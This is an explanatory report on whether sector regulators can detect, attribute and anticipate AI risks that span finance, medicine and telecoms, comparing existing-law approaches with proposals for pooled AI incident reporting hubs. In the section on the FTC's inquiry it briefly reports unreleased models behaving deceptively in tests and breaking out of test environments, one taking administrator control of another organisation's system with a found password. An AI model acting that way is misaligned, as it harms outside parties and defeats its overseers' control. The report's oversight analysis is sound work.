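# Whether sector-by-sector oversight can notice risks from general-purpose AI that cross domains

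## What sector regulators watch, and what it means to notice a risk

Most governments divide the oversight of business among sector regulators, which are public bodies whose powers each cover one field. One supervises banks, another oversees medicines and medical devices, another sets rules for telephone networks, and in many countries another enforces the law on personal data. Each has its own statutes and specialists and collects reports of problems in its field.

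Some AI models can be used across these fields, with a single model able to answer a medical question, draft a loan application and hold a phone conversation. If such a model makes some kind of harm easier to commit, the cases may be spread across several regulators, with perhaps only a few reported to each. Governments, researchers and industry groups disagree about whether anyone would notice the pattern. That depends largely on who receives which reports, and on who learns about a new ability before criminals do.

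### How the United States divides the work

No US agency has general authority over AI. The Congressional Research Service, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that Congress had passed fewer than thirty of the hundreds of bills since 2017 that mentioned AI, and that none of these laws created broad powers over how companies develop or use it. Agencies apply the powers they already hold. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a principle, followed by three administrations, of regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under this principle, a lender that scores applicants with AI answers to the same financial regulator as one that scores them by hand.

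The usual argument for sector-by-sector oversight is expertise. *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023), by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues against a federal AI agency on the grounds that harm in consumer finance and harm in healthcare involve very different criteria. In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI and to work through existing regulators and industry-led standards. Financial regulators seem content with this approach. Most rely on existing law and consider their powers generally sufficient to monitor AI risks, according to CU Times (2025), which reported on a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress.

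Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* argues the opposite, that agencies each handling the effects in their own sector do not add up to a national policy, and that AI companies need a specialised overseer. For now, oversight is left to the older agencies, though Congress may change that. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development*, reported dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in September 2026. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the November elections, found support for heavier regulation among the new members, but noted that any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

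Finance has the most regulators. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects and analyses financial intelligence to protect the financial system from money laundering, terrorist financing and other illicit activity. It relies mainly on suspicious activity reports, which financial institutions file confidentially when they suspect a crime. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces consumer law on financial products and takes complaints about them. Bank supervisors such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation take complaints about the banks they regulate.

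Outside finance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the safety of drugs and medical devices. Software can count as a device, and The Dispatch's *The Biden Administration's Approach to AI, Explained* gives diagnostic tools as an example. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates interstate and international communications by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable, so its rules cover telephone companies.

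The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the economy. Its statute excludes banks, as well as telephone companies when they act as common carriers. The FTC is also the closest thing the United States has to a national privacy regulator, because the country has no general data protection authority. In other countries, such an authority is an independent body that enforces one general law on personal data against both companies and public bodies.

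The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center is not a regulator, but it takes reports from the public about internet crime, including identity theft, data breaches and scams.

The boundaries between these bodies affect what each can know. GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2025), an audit of federal work against scams, covers thirteen agencies that work largely independently, each under its own mandate. Eight of them take scam complaints from consumers. FinCEN does not, because its reports come from financial institutions. The OCC told the auditors that it cannot process a complaint from someone who is not a customer of the bank in question, so a victim who sends money to a scammer's account at another bank cannot complain to the OCC about that bank. The Federal Reserve refers complaints about internet fraud to the FBI centre, consumer fraud to the FTC and mail fraud to the postal inspectors, so a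 scam that begins with an email and ends with a posted cheque could plausibly go to any of the three.

Complaint volumes also differ. For 2023, the FBI estimated about 589,400 scam complaints, with losses of $10.55 billion. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), GAO's testimony to a congressional committee, reports that the CFPB estimated 3,210 complaints that year that might concern scams on person-to-person payment platforms. The two figures measure different things, so they should not be read as estimates of the same total. FTC officials told GAO that no single agency has jurisdiction over the full range of fraud.

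### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The United Kingdom also relies on its existing regulators. Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap* explains that they use their current powers to apply five non-statutory principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability. In 2024 the government asked the regulators of finance, communications, energy and workplace safety, among others, to set out their plans for AI. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that the science ministry would look for gaps and help the regulators work consistently, while leaving regulation to them. Critics doubt that this is enough. Louise McCormack, an AI consultant, told Computer Weekly that general-purpose AI "does not respect the boundaries of traditional regulators".

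The European Union has a general AI law in addition to its sector laws. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, requires assessment and monitoring for high-risk uses, and requires disclosure where a system could deceive people. It places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Product-safety and data protection laws still apply. Most of the high-risk duties have not started because a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

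### One model, many products

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that firms build into products in many industries. The developer is the organisation that trains it. The developer often offers the model through its own app. It may also sell access to other firms, whose software sends users' requests to the model over the internet and shows the answers under those firms' own brands. Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy.

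Suppose three firms buy access to the same model. A hospital supplier uses it in a tool that writes up consultations, a bank uses it for customer chat, and a telephone company uses it to answer calls. The medical regulator deals with the supplier, the banking regulator with the bank, and the communications regulator with the telephone company. Each regulator records the model's developer, if at all, only as a vendor to the firm it deals with.

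The FDA regulates the companies that make infusion pumps, so when a pump is reported as faulty, the agency can compel the manufacturer to act, and the manufacturer can fix the design. A report of a bad answer from the bank's chat service, however, concerns the bank, which can switch the service off but can't retrain the model. The bank also probably doesn't know whether the hospital supplier has had the same problem.

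Misuse puts regulators even further from the developer. A swindler using a consumer app or a downloaded model has no regulator in any useful sense. The regulated firm is the bank that moves the money or the company that carries the call, and it may have no dealings with the developer. The FTC can still act against a developer that misleads its own customers, and a developer that marketed its model for diagnosing disease would have to deal with the FDA. But usually the firm that files the report did not make the model and may not know that one was involved.

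### Detection, attribution and anticipation

An incident report is a record of actual or suspected harm that a firm, a professional or a victim sends to a public body. Examples include a bank's suspicious activity report and a pensioner's complaint to the FBI centre. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A capability jump is a marked, rapid rise in what a model or family of models can do.

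"Noticing" a risk from AI can mean three things. Detection is noticing that a kind of harm is rising. Attribution is tracing that rise to a particular model, tool or capability. Anticipation is learning of a capability before it has caused harm. A regulator can do one of these without the others.

Suppose a banking regulator receives about 200 reports a month of forged payslips in loan applications. In an ordinary month the count is between 170 and 230. In May it reaches 260, in June 380 and in July 510. An analyst spots the change in June and the regulator warns every lender in the country, which counts as detection and is prompt by most standards.

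The analyst then tries to find the cause. Each report lists the lender, the date and the sum at stake, but not the tool used, because the lender saw only a finished document. Several explanations fit. A developer released a model in April that can draw a convincing payslip. A payroll company lost a large file of genuine payslips in March, and forgers may be copying from those. Two big lenders also began to accept photographs of documents in the spring. These explanations call for very different remedies. Lenders might have to stop trusting the look of any document, the payroll company might have to change its template, or the two lenders might have to go back to asking for originals.

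The regulator can test the last explanation with its own data. If forgeries rose just as fast at lenders that still insist on originals, the photographs are not the main cause. But it cannot tell the other two explanations apart, because the payroll company reported its breach to a privacy regulator and only the developer has records of what people asked the model to make. Pharmacists' reports might help. If they showed more forged prescriptions over the same months, the model could explain the increase, but stolen payslips could not. The banking regulator has no reason to ask a medical regulator about prescriptions, so it fails to identify the cause.

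Anticipation had already failed. In February, the developer's testers found that the model could reproduce a payslip from a single photograph, but nobody told the banking regulator. If the regulator had known, it could have advised lenders in March to confirm salaries directly with employers, two months before the first unusual count.

A lender that catches a forgery before paying out has suffered no loss. If lenders report only losses and leave out these near misses, the rise in forgeries looks smaller than it is, and the analyst may not notice it until July.

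One of the three can also occur without the others. Police who find a swindler's requests to a model on a seized laptop have attributed one crime, but they have not learned whether such crimes are becoming more common. A regulator may hear of a new capability in advance and never see the widespread harm it expected.

Sector agencies do try to detect risks. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* describes the trend analyses that the bureau publishes from financial institutions' filings to identify patterns that no single institution could see. Federal arrangements for anticipating risks have been less settled. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of certain very large models to report to the federal government on training and testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order's initial computing threshold was higher than any model then in use had reached,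 and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In its 2026 recommendations, the White House asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models, partly by consulting the developers. That passage does not mention the regulators of banks, medicines or telephone networks, and a security agency may not consider a capability that worries a lender to be its responsibility.

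### Three views and four questions of fact

Defenders of sector oversight argue that harm always occurs in some field, and that the regulator of that field is best placed to notice and judge it. Others argue that regulators must pool their reports and analyse them together, because an increase too small to notice in any one field may be clear in the total. A third camp argues that overseers must monitor the model itself, through reports from developers and outside testers, because reports of harm come late and seldom identify the model involved.

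These camps disagree on four questions of fact. The first is what the incident records contain, and in particular whether anything in them could point to a model. The second is whether pooled reports would in practice reveal a rise that separate counts miss. The third is whether agencies would share what they hold, since pooling depends on law and habit as much as on statistics. The fourth is whether warnings of a new capability reach regulators before the harm occurs.

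## The view that sector regulators can see the risks that matter

Defenders of sector oversight argue that a model does damage only when it harms someone in a particular field, for example when a person loses money, takes the wrong medicine or misses out on a job. They say a competent regulator of that field should see the damage even if nobody is monitoring the model.

Much of this case comes from two policy papers. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025) responds to a White House request for examples of federal rules that hold back AI. The center is a US research organisation whose funders include firms with interests for and against the ideas it publishes. The Productivity Commission, an independent research body of the Australian government, gave the government similar advice in *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024). Both papers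 are mainly about whether AI needs new rules and deal with noticing new risks only in passing.

### Knowing what is normal

The commission holds that deciding whether AI needs regulation requires looking at the outcomes of particular uses. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that rules against imagined harms would probably miss the real ones or cost more than they saved. The commission therefore recommends "patience, to wait to see what uses actually develop".

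It also recommends that governments compare AI with the realistic alternative. For a self-driving vehicle, that is a safe, licensed human driver, and for a diagnostic tool, it is a family doctor working without the tool. A medical regulator is more likely than a new AI agency to know how well that doctor performs. Detecting risks depends on the same sort of knowledge. In the payslip example, the analyst could tell that 260 forgeries in a month was high only because they knew the usual count was about 200.

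The British government's case for sector regulators rests partly on speed. According to the Productivity Commission, the government designed its 2023 framework so that these regulators could "quickly resolve sudden and unpredictable disruptions" with targeted measures. They already have legal powers and industry contacts, which a new body would have to build. The government was also considering some coordination through a central body that regulators would have to consult before issuing AI guidelines.

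### Laws that apply whatever the tool

The next step in the argument is that most law is technology-neutral, meaning it forbids an outcome regardless of the tool that produced it. The commission gives the example of AI that plays inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers on the road for too long. Australia already limits driving hours, so this use is illegal without an AI law.

Fruits and colleagues cite two American cases. The FTC acted against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer" without having tested whether its AI could do legal work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reached a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup over claims that its recruiting software automatically rejected older applicants. Fruits and colleagues consider the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices efficient because it applies based on whether consumers were deceived or injured, not on whether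 the company used an algorithm.

A regulator can often stop a harm without identifying the model behind it. If a banking regulator tells lenders to confirm salaries with employers, they will catch many forged payslips, whether the forgers used a new model or a stolen file. This is probably the strongest argument for the view, since identifying the model is slow and the remedy may not depend on it.

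The American cases are weaker evidence that regulators can notice such risks. In each case an identifiable firm sold or used the software, so the agency had someone to investigate. None required an agency to spot a rise in harm caused by thousands of unconnected people using the same model. The cases show that the agencies have legal authority, but not that they have the information they need to use it.

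Both papers also admit that existing rules have limits. The commission accepts that AI may let people commit familiar offences faster or on a larger scale, "in ways that are difficult to stop", and it reports concerns that regulators generally lack the technical skills to oversee AI. It recommends that governments first check whether existing rules cover a risk, then try to clarify or amend them, and write new ones only if that fails. Fruits and colleagues complain that some rules assume a human operator or a product that never changes. The FDA's approval process for devices, for example, suits a pacemaker better than diagnostic software that learns from new scans.

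The FDA has partly addressed that problem. Under guidance it completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe in advance how it expects to modify its software and how it will test and monitor the changes. This lets a sector regulator learn something about how a model behaves over time, at least when the model is part of a medical device. The commission suggests another method, borrowed from bank supervision, in which regulators would test AI models in extreme scenarios to find rare failures. That could help a sector regulator anticipate some failures as well as detect them.

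### Waiting only works if someone is watching

Fruits and colleagues propose "strategic forbearance", under which agencies would enforce existing law and gather evidence before anyone wrote detailed rules for AI. The economic reason is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. That benefit is lost if a rule is hard to undo and the feared harm never appears.

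The argument depends heavily on whether regulators notice the harm. In an invented example, a permanent rule would cost $100 million and prevent a harm that has a 30% chance of being serious. If the harm is serious and regulators notice it within a year, victims lose $50 million before the rule takes effect, and the total cost including the rule is $150 million. If nobody notices, the losses reach $400 million. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of $45 million if detection is certain and $120 million if there is no detection, compared with $100 million for acting at once. With these figures, waiting is cheaper only if the chance of noticing is above about 27%.

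Fruits and colleagues cite commercial spaceflight as a precedent. A 2004 law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from setting safety rules for human spaceflight until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. Meanwhile the agency licensed launches and investigated accidents, and by the end it had enough flight data to write rules from experience. But it oversaw every launch and landing, and crashes are hard to miss. Most people who use a general-purpose model need no licence, and a successful document forgery may never be discovered. Fruits and colleagues want agencies to observe how developers test their systems and what failures occur in practice, but few sector regulators have a routine way to observe the testing.

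### Several watchers instead of one

A risk that crosses sectors has more chances to be noticed when several regulators watch for it independently. Neither paper makes this argument, but it strengthens their position. Suppose a model causes trouble in three sectors, and each regulator has a 40% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. A single AI agency would have to catch about 94% of such problems to match that. Separate regulators also have different staff and methods, so a budget cut or a mistaken theory at one does not stop the others from working.

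The misses may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all three regulators miss the trouble for a shared reason, perhaps because none of their forms has a space for the tool that the offender used. Otherwise, each regulator independently has a 25% chance of missing it. Any one regulator still has a 40% chance of missing it (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). But the chance that all three miss it is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or about 21%, and adding more regulators cannot bring it below 20%.

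Having more regulators watch for a risk also produces more false alarms. If each of the three regulators wrongly sees a rise in one month out of twenty, at least one of them will do so in about one month out of seven. And when one regulator does notice trouble, the other sectors benefit only if that regulator stops it at the source or tells someone else.

### The FTC's inquiry into developers

Some existing agencies have powers broad enough to reach developers directly. The FTC is the main American example, and in 2026 it used its consumer protection powers on two of the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

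The FTC began its inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and announced it at the end of September. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) described it as the first major US regulatory action after reports of AI systems going rogue. Technology executives had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before.

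On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for evidence similar to a subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than fifty pages. The demands covered a wide range for a single request from one agency: security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic listed the subjects of its demand as consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026).

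The FTC went further on 26 October and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson said that people at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By early December the FTC had announced no findings, complaint or settlement.

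Even without an outcome, the inquiry supports the claim that existing law can reach a developer. A change to a model's design could protect users in every sector at once, but a bank supervisor would be unlikely to get one by writing to a bank. States also have general powers of this kind. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Fruits and colleagues would leave such powers in place but want Congress to stop states from regulating how developers design, train and test models.

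The inquiry gives less reason to think that regulators notice problems on their own. It followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and the developers held much of the evidence. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed in its filing that four of its models had broken out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password and took administrator control of another organisation's system. Almazora reported that Anthropic notified those affected but had not previously made these failures public.

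It isn't clear whether consumer complaints, press reports, the companies' own accounts or something else prompted the FTC to start in the summer, and the agency declined to comment further to CBS News. In early October, a White House task force that the FTC's chair helps lead announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately, according to Curi. Officials would have had less need for this requirement if they expected to find such incidents in their complaint files.

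### A common cause that looks like a local nuisance

The main objection to sector oversight is that each regulator may deal with its own part of a problem and never learn that the parts have one cause. Suppose a hospital supplier, a bank and a telephone company all buy access to the same model, and an update makes it prone to inventing figures in long documents. A few of the supplier's consultation notes show the wrong dose, the bank's chat service misquotes its fees, and the telephone company's assistant promises discounts that do not exist. The supplier adds a manual check, the bank switches its service off for a week, and the telephone company refunds some customers.

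Each regulator then closes its case, having done its job, but the fault remains in the model and may next affect insurers or schools. The truck example has the same weakness, because an inspector can fine every driver who exceeds the limit without discovering that thousands of them use the same app.

Defenders can reply that informal contact and shared alerts are enough. An official who suspects a wider problem can call a counterpart, and a warning in one sector can put others on guard, as FinCEN's alert to banks about deepfakes might. Fruits and colleagues come close to this reply when they propose a working group of the FTC, the Justice Department, the employment regulator and sector agencies, and regular meetings at which agencies' AI coordinators would "share lessons learned". The working group would try to agree on how existing statutes apply to AI, and the proposal doesn't require anyone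 to compare incident reports. Still, an official who mentions invented fees at a coordinators' meeting may learn that another agency has seen invented doses.

A list of successful alerts cannot show whether this happens often enough, because it would leave out shared causes that nobody recognised. A fairer test would start with causes that came to light in some other way, such as a fraud kit that police seized or a model fault that a developer disclosed. Investigators could then search each agency's files for the earliest related case and find out when the agency recognised the connection and who told it.

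The reply would hold up if agencies usually connected related cases themselves, through a call or an alert, while losses were still small. It would fail if several agencies had held related cases for months and then learned of the link from the developer or a newspaper. A warning to banks helps a medical regulator only if it reaches that regulator and describes something its staff can look for in their own reports. GAO found that thirteen federal agencies work largely independently against scams, which is early evidence against the reply, although agencies with separate programmes can still call one another.

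## The view that reports must be pooled across sectors

Supporters of pooling want related cases to be connected without relying on one official happening to call another. Under most proposals, regulators would keep their powers but record AI incidents in a common format and send copies to a central body.

Pooled reports could make small rises in errors easier to detect, but they could help even more with finding the cause. A bank's chat service might misquote a fee for many reasons. But if a hospital supplier and a telephone company also report invented figures in the same month, the likely causes narrow to what the three firms have in common.

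### Proposals for a central picture

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made this case to the UK government in 2024. Its paper *AI incident reporting*, by Shaffer Shane, argued that the science ministry "lacks a central, up-to-date picture" of AI incidents as they emerge. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014, and Shaffer Shane thought the government should not have to learn of new harms from the news. Some regulators would collect some reports, but probably not reports of the new harms that the most capable models pose. One example was harm from AI companions and therapists, which may have no obvious sector regulator.

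The recommendations were modest. The ministry would set up reporting for AI failures in the government's own services, ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and build the capacity to investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

In the same year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president, recommended combining sector rules with a central capacity. NTIA listed this combination among the areas of significant agreement in the more than 1,400 comments it received. It suggested that the government might keep registries of AI adverse incidents, high-risk deployments and audits. Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, a law firm's summary, also lists a platform for receiving the incident reports.

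Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced a more detailed design. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed a "federated" framework, in which one authority sets minimum requirements and many agencies apply them in their own fields. Reports would arrive in three ways:

- Organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
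- Individuals and groups could volunteer reports of other incidents under published guidelines.
- Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups could file citizen reports.

Dixon and Frase also wanted an independent board, like those in transport, to investigate the causes of major incidents. They argued for a common format partly because voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They found the same problem in AI, where only two organisations were actively collecting incidents of all kinds. Both relied on the public to submit press reports, and each classified harm in its own way.

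*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a voluntary national hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and has no enforcement role. Companies, researchers and the public could all report, and could choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff. The forms would allow a lot of detail but require very little. Contributors who let the hub share a redacted version of their report might get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation put the same idea to Congress in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025).

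The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, also wants a national database, but with some compulsory reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. The article lists the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes a federal AI agency, among the supporters of such a database. A group can therefore favour pooled reports and still want to leave regulation to the sectors.

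### Harms that appear only after release

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that reports of harm are needed even though developers can test a model before release, because many risks depend on where and how people use it. These include known unknowns, such as how a model will behave in a hospital, and unknown unknowns, such as an ability or a use that nobody foresaw. Firms that adapt a model for their own products can also weaken its safeguards without meaning to, and the developer's tests will not cover the altered version.

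Gailmard and colleagues propose adverse event reporting for AI, which medical regulators already use for drugs on sale. Such a system defines a reportable event by what happened, such as a death or a serious malfunction, so regulators do not have to list every cause in advance. Through its reporting systems for drugs and devices, the FDA has found risks that it had not specified beforehand.

One of their examples is RADAR, a partnership of academics and regulators founded in 1998. It found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that both clinical trials and routine reporting systems had missed. The researchers found them by investigating individual cases, which suggests that an AI hub would need investigators as well as a database.

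In the Stanford design, developers would have to report a short list of severe events, and users could report anything else. Where a sector already has a reporting system, AI incidents would go through it, with a cross-reference whenever an incident might affect another agency. Reports would also reach a central intake, which would pass them to the FDA, the FTC, the road safety regulator or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Gailmard and colleagues think many of these agencies may already have the powers they need and mainly lack information.

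Supporters of pooling admit four limits, one of which is that reports do not show how common a harm is unless someone knows how much people use the model. Suppose a hub receives 60 reports about one model and 6 about another. If people use the first model a hundred times as often, it has a tenth as many reports per use. Developers hold most usage figures, so a hub would need their cooperation even to interpret its own counts.

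Another limit is that people must recognise an AI incident before they can report it. A clerk who notices a wrong total may correct it without considering it an AI incident, and the victim of a forgery may never learn what tool the forger used. Because pooling cannot recover facts that nobody recorded, this is probably the most serious limit for misuse.

The remaining two concern design. A new system will add duplicate paperwork unless it works with existing ones, and a narrow initial list would leave out familiar harms such as bias.

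### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in US industries where failures can kill people or do serious damage. They used earlier articles to identify nine industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They drew seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ from the literature on these industries and on AI governance, then classified selected systems from each industry.

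The table applies the seven dimensions to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Dimension | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who files and who receives | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Aviation staff file, NASA receives |
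| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, actual harm | Mainly near misses and other safety incidents |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes identifying details |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Regular feedback on hazards |

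Wei and Heim chose industries where reporting was already well established, so their study is a better guide to how to build a reporting system than to whether one would work for AI. They did not compare costs with benefits, and they say other methods might serve the same goals better.

Which agency should host a reporting system depends on the system's goal. Regulators usually receive mandatory reports, because they can penalise a firm or order a remedy. But a firm will hesitate to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that can fine it, and some regulators may not want to solicit reports that make their own work look bad. An agency without enforcement powers avoids both problems. For example, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System but doesn't regulate airlines, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million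 reports since 1975.

NASA runs a similar programme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, so a neutral host is not enough to make companies join. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing to take part as airlines, because the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

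Firms can avoid reporting problems when the rules are vague. When US rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety. Many states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Wei and Heim suggest that companies file a short initial report soon after discovering a severe AI incident, which they could amend as they investigate.

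Reports of near misses could provide far more data than reports of harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A scheme that collected only serious injuries would have missed almost all of these incidents. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and researchers agree that it should not lead to punishment.

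Confidentiality affects how much people report. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file if courts could not obtain the reports. But when reports are fully anonymous, nobody can go back to the reporter with questions. If a hub's staff need to trace a fault to a model, it seems better for them to know who filed the report and to remove the name before sharing it.

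The study's best evidence for pooling comes from reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that the database already had from other sources. The gain was useful but modest, and a bird strike is much easier to recognise than a forged document.

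Pesticides are a closer parallel to AI, since the harm can reach farm workers and consumers far from the manufacturer. Reports of this harm pass between poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies. Cybersecurity is a cautionary example because 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes the data hard to combine.

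### One report, from filing to feedback

To see how a federated system would work, suppose that on 3 March the developer updates the model that invents figures in long documents. A week later a nurse notices that a consultation note lists a dose of 50 milligrams where the doctor said 5, and corrects it before the patient takes anything. The hospital tells the company that supplies the note-writing tool. If the tool counts as a medical device, the supplier files a report with the FDA.

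The form has a common part that would be the same for a bank or a telephone company. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose that this part cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. In this case, the technical data would include the model's name, its version and the date of the last update. The FDA adds its own questions about the drug, the dose and the patient.

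The FDA keeps the case and sends the common part to the hub. Cybersecurity law provides a model, since federal agencies that receive certain cyber incident reports must share them with CISA. The hub could also accept reports directly from firms that don't know which agency to approach, then forward them. The Coast Guard's National Response Center already does this for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies.

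At the hub, an analyst first checks whether someone has already reported the incident. This takes work because many reports can describe the same incident. In September 2023 the AI Incident Database, one of the two collections that Dixon and Frase examined, held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents. The analyst then searches for the same model version and finds two more cases that, like the first, began after the update: a bank reported misquoted fees on 14 March, and a telephone company reported false discounts on 19 March.

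The hub asks the developer to investigate, and the developer reproduces the fault. The hub then alerts the FDA, the banking regulator and the FCC, and sends a redacted warning to other firms that use the model. The notice to the FDA gives the model version, the date the trouble began, the number of related cases in other sectors and the developer's proposed fix. The FDA can now ask other device makers whether they use the same version. The agency still decides whether to order a recall, because the hub has no power over medical devices.

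Without the hub, the FDA would have known only about one wrong dose and a supplier that had added a manual check. But the system works only if all three firms file reports and know which version they were using. The bank might treat its misquoted fees as a customer service problem and not report them. In a report on the forged payslips discussed earlier, the version field would be blank.

### Cost, liability and useless reports

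When NTIA published its recommendations, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected that companies would hire auditors and lawyers instead of AI developers. Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks, according to ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024). The objection was to NTIA's overall regulatory approach, but it applies to any compulsory scheme.

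Supporters reply that reporting is cheaper than licensing or audits. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that a company bears the cost only when something goes wrong, and that agencies can build on systems they already run. Several people worked on both this report and the Stanford paper, so the two endorsements are not independent.

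The government's own costs are harder to estimate. Croxton and colleagues estimate that their voluntary hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. That is at least as much as the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute, which Gailmard and colleagues give as $10 million. A mandatory scheme would probably cost much more. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory cyber incident reporting will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far greater.

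Liability is a harder objection. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Bloomberg Government that incident reporting could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society replied that reporting would reduce that risk, because a company that learned from other firms' incidents and improved its product could show a court that it had acted reasonably.

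That may be true of a company that fixes the problem, but one that files a report and then does little has written evidence against itself. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) considers this the main reason that companies do not share incidents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and strongly supports reporting, so the admission carries some weight. Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect companies from punitive enforcement if they reported promptly and had not been wilfully negligent. But a safe harbour from regulators would not stop an injured customer from suing, so Congress would probably also have to limit the use of reports in court.

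The third objection is that a hub would fill with reports that nobody could use. Thierer warned that disclosure rules sometimes do not "produce information that's all that useful" and suggested focusing on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Most supporters have accepted much of this. Gailmard and colleagues and the California report both propose starting with a narrow list of reportable events and widening it later.

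A narrow list of reportable incidents would make the reports easier to handle, but it would weaken the case for pooling. Sector regulators are most likely to miss a common cause when each sees only a few minor cases. Under The Future Society's list, a company would not have to report a corrected dose, a misquoted fee or a false discount. Those cases would reach the hub only if firms volunteered them, and voluntary reporting tends to miss incidents. A possible compromise is to require very short reports, with little more than the model version and the type of failure, for a wider range of incidents. This would increase the number of reports, but software could sort most of them.

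### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

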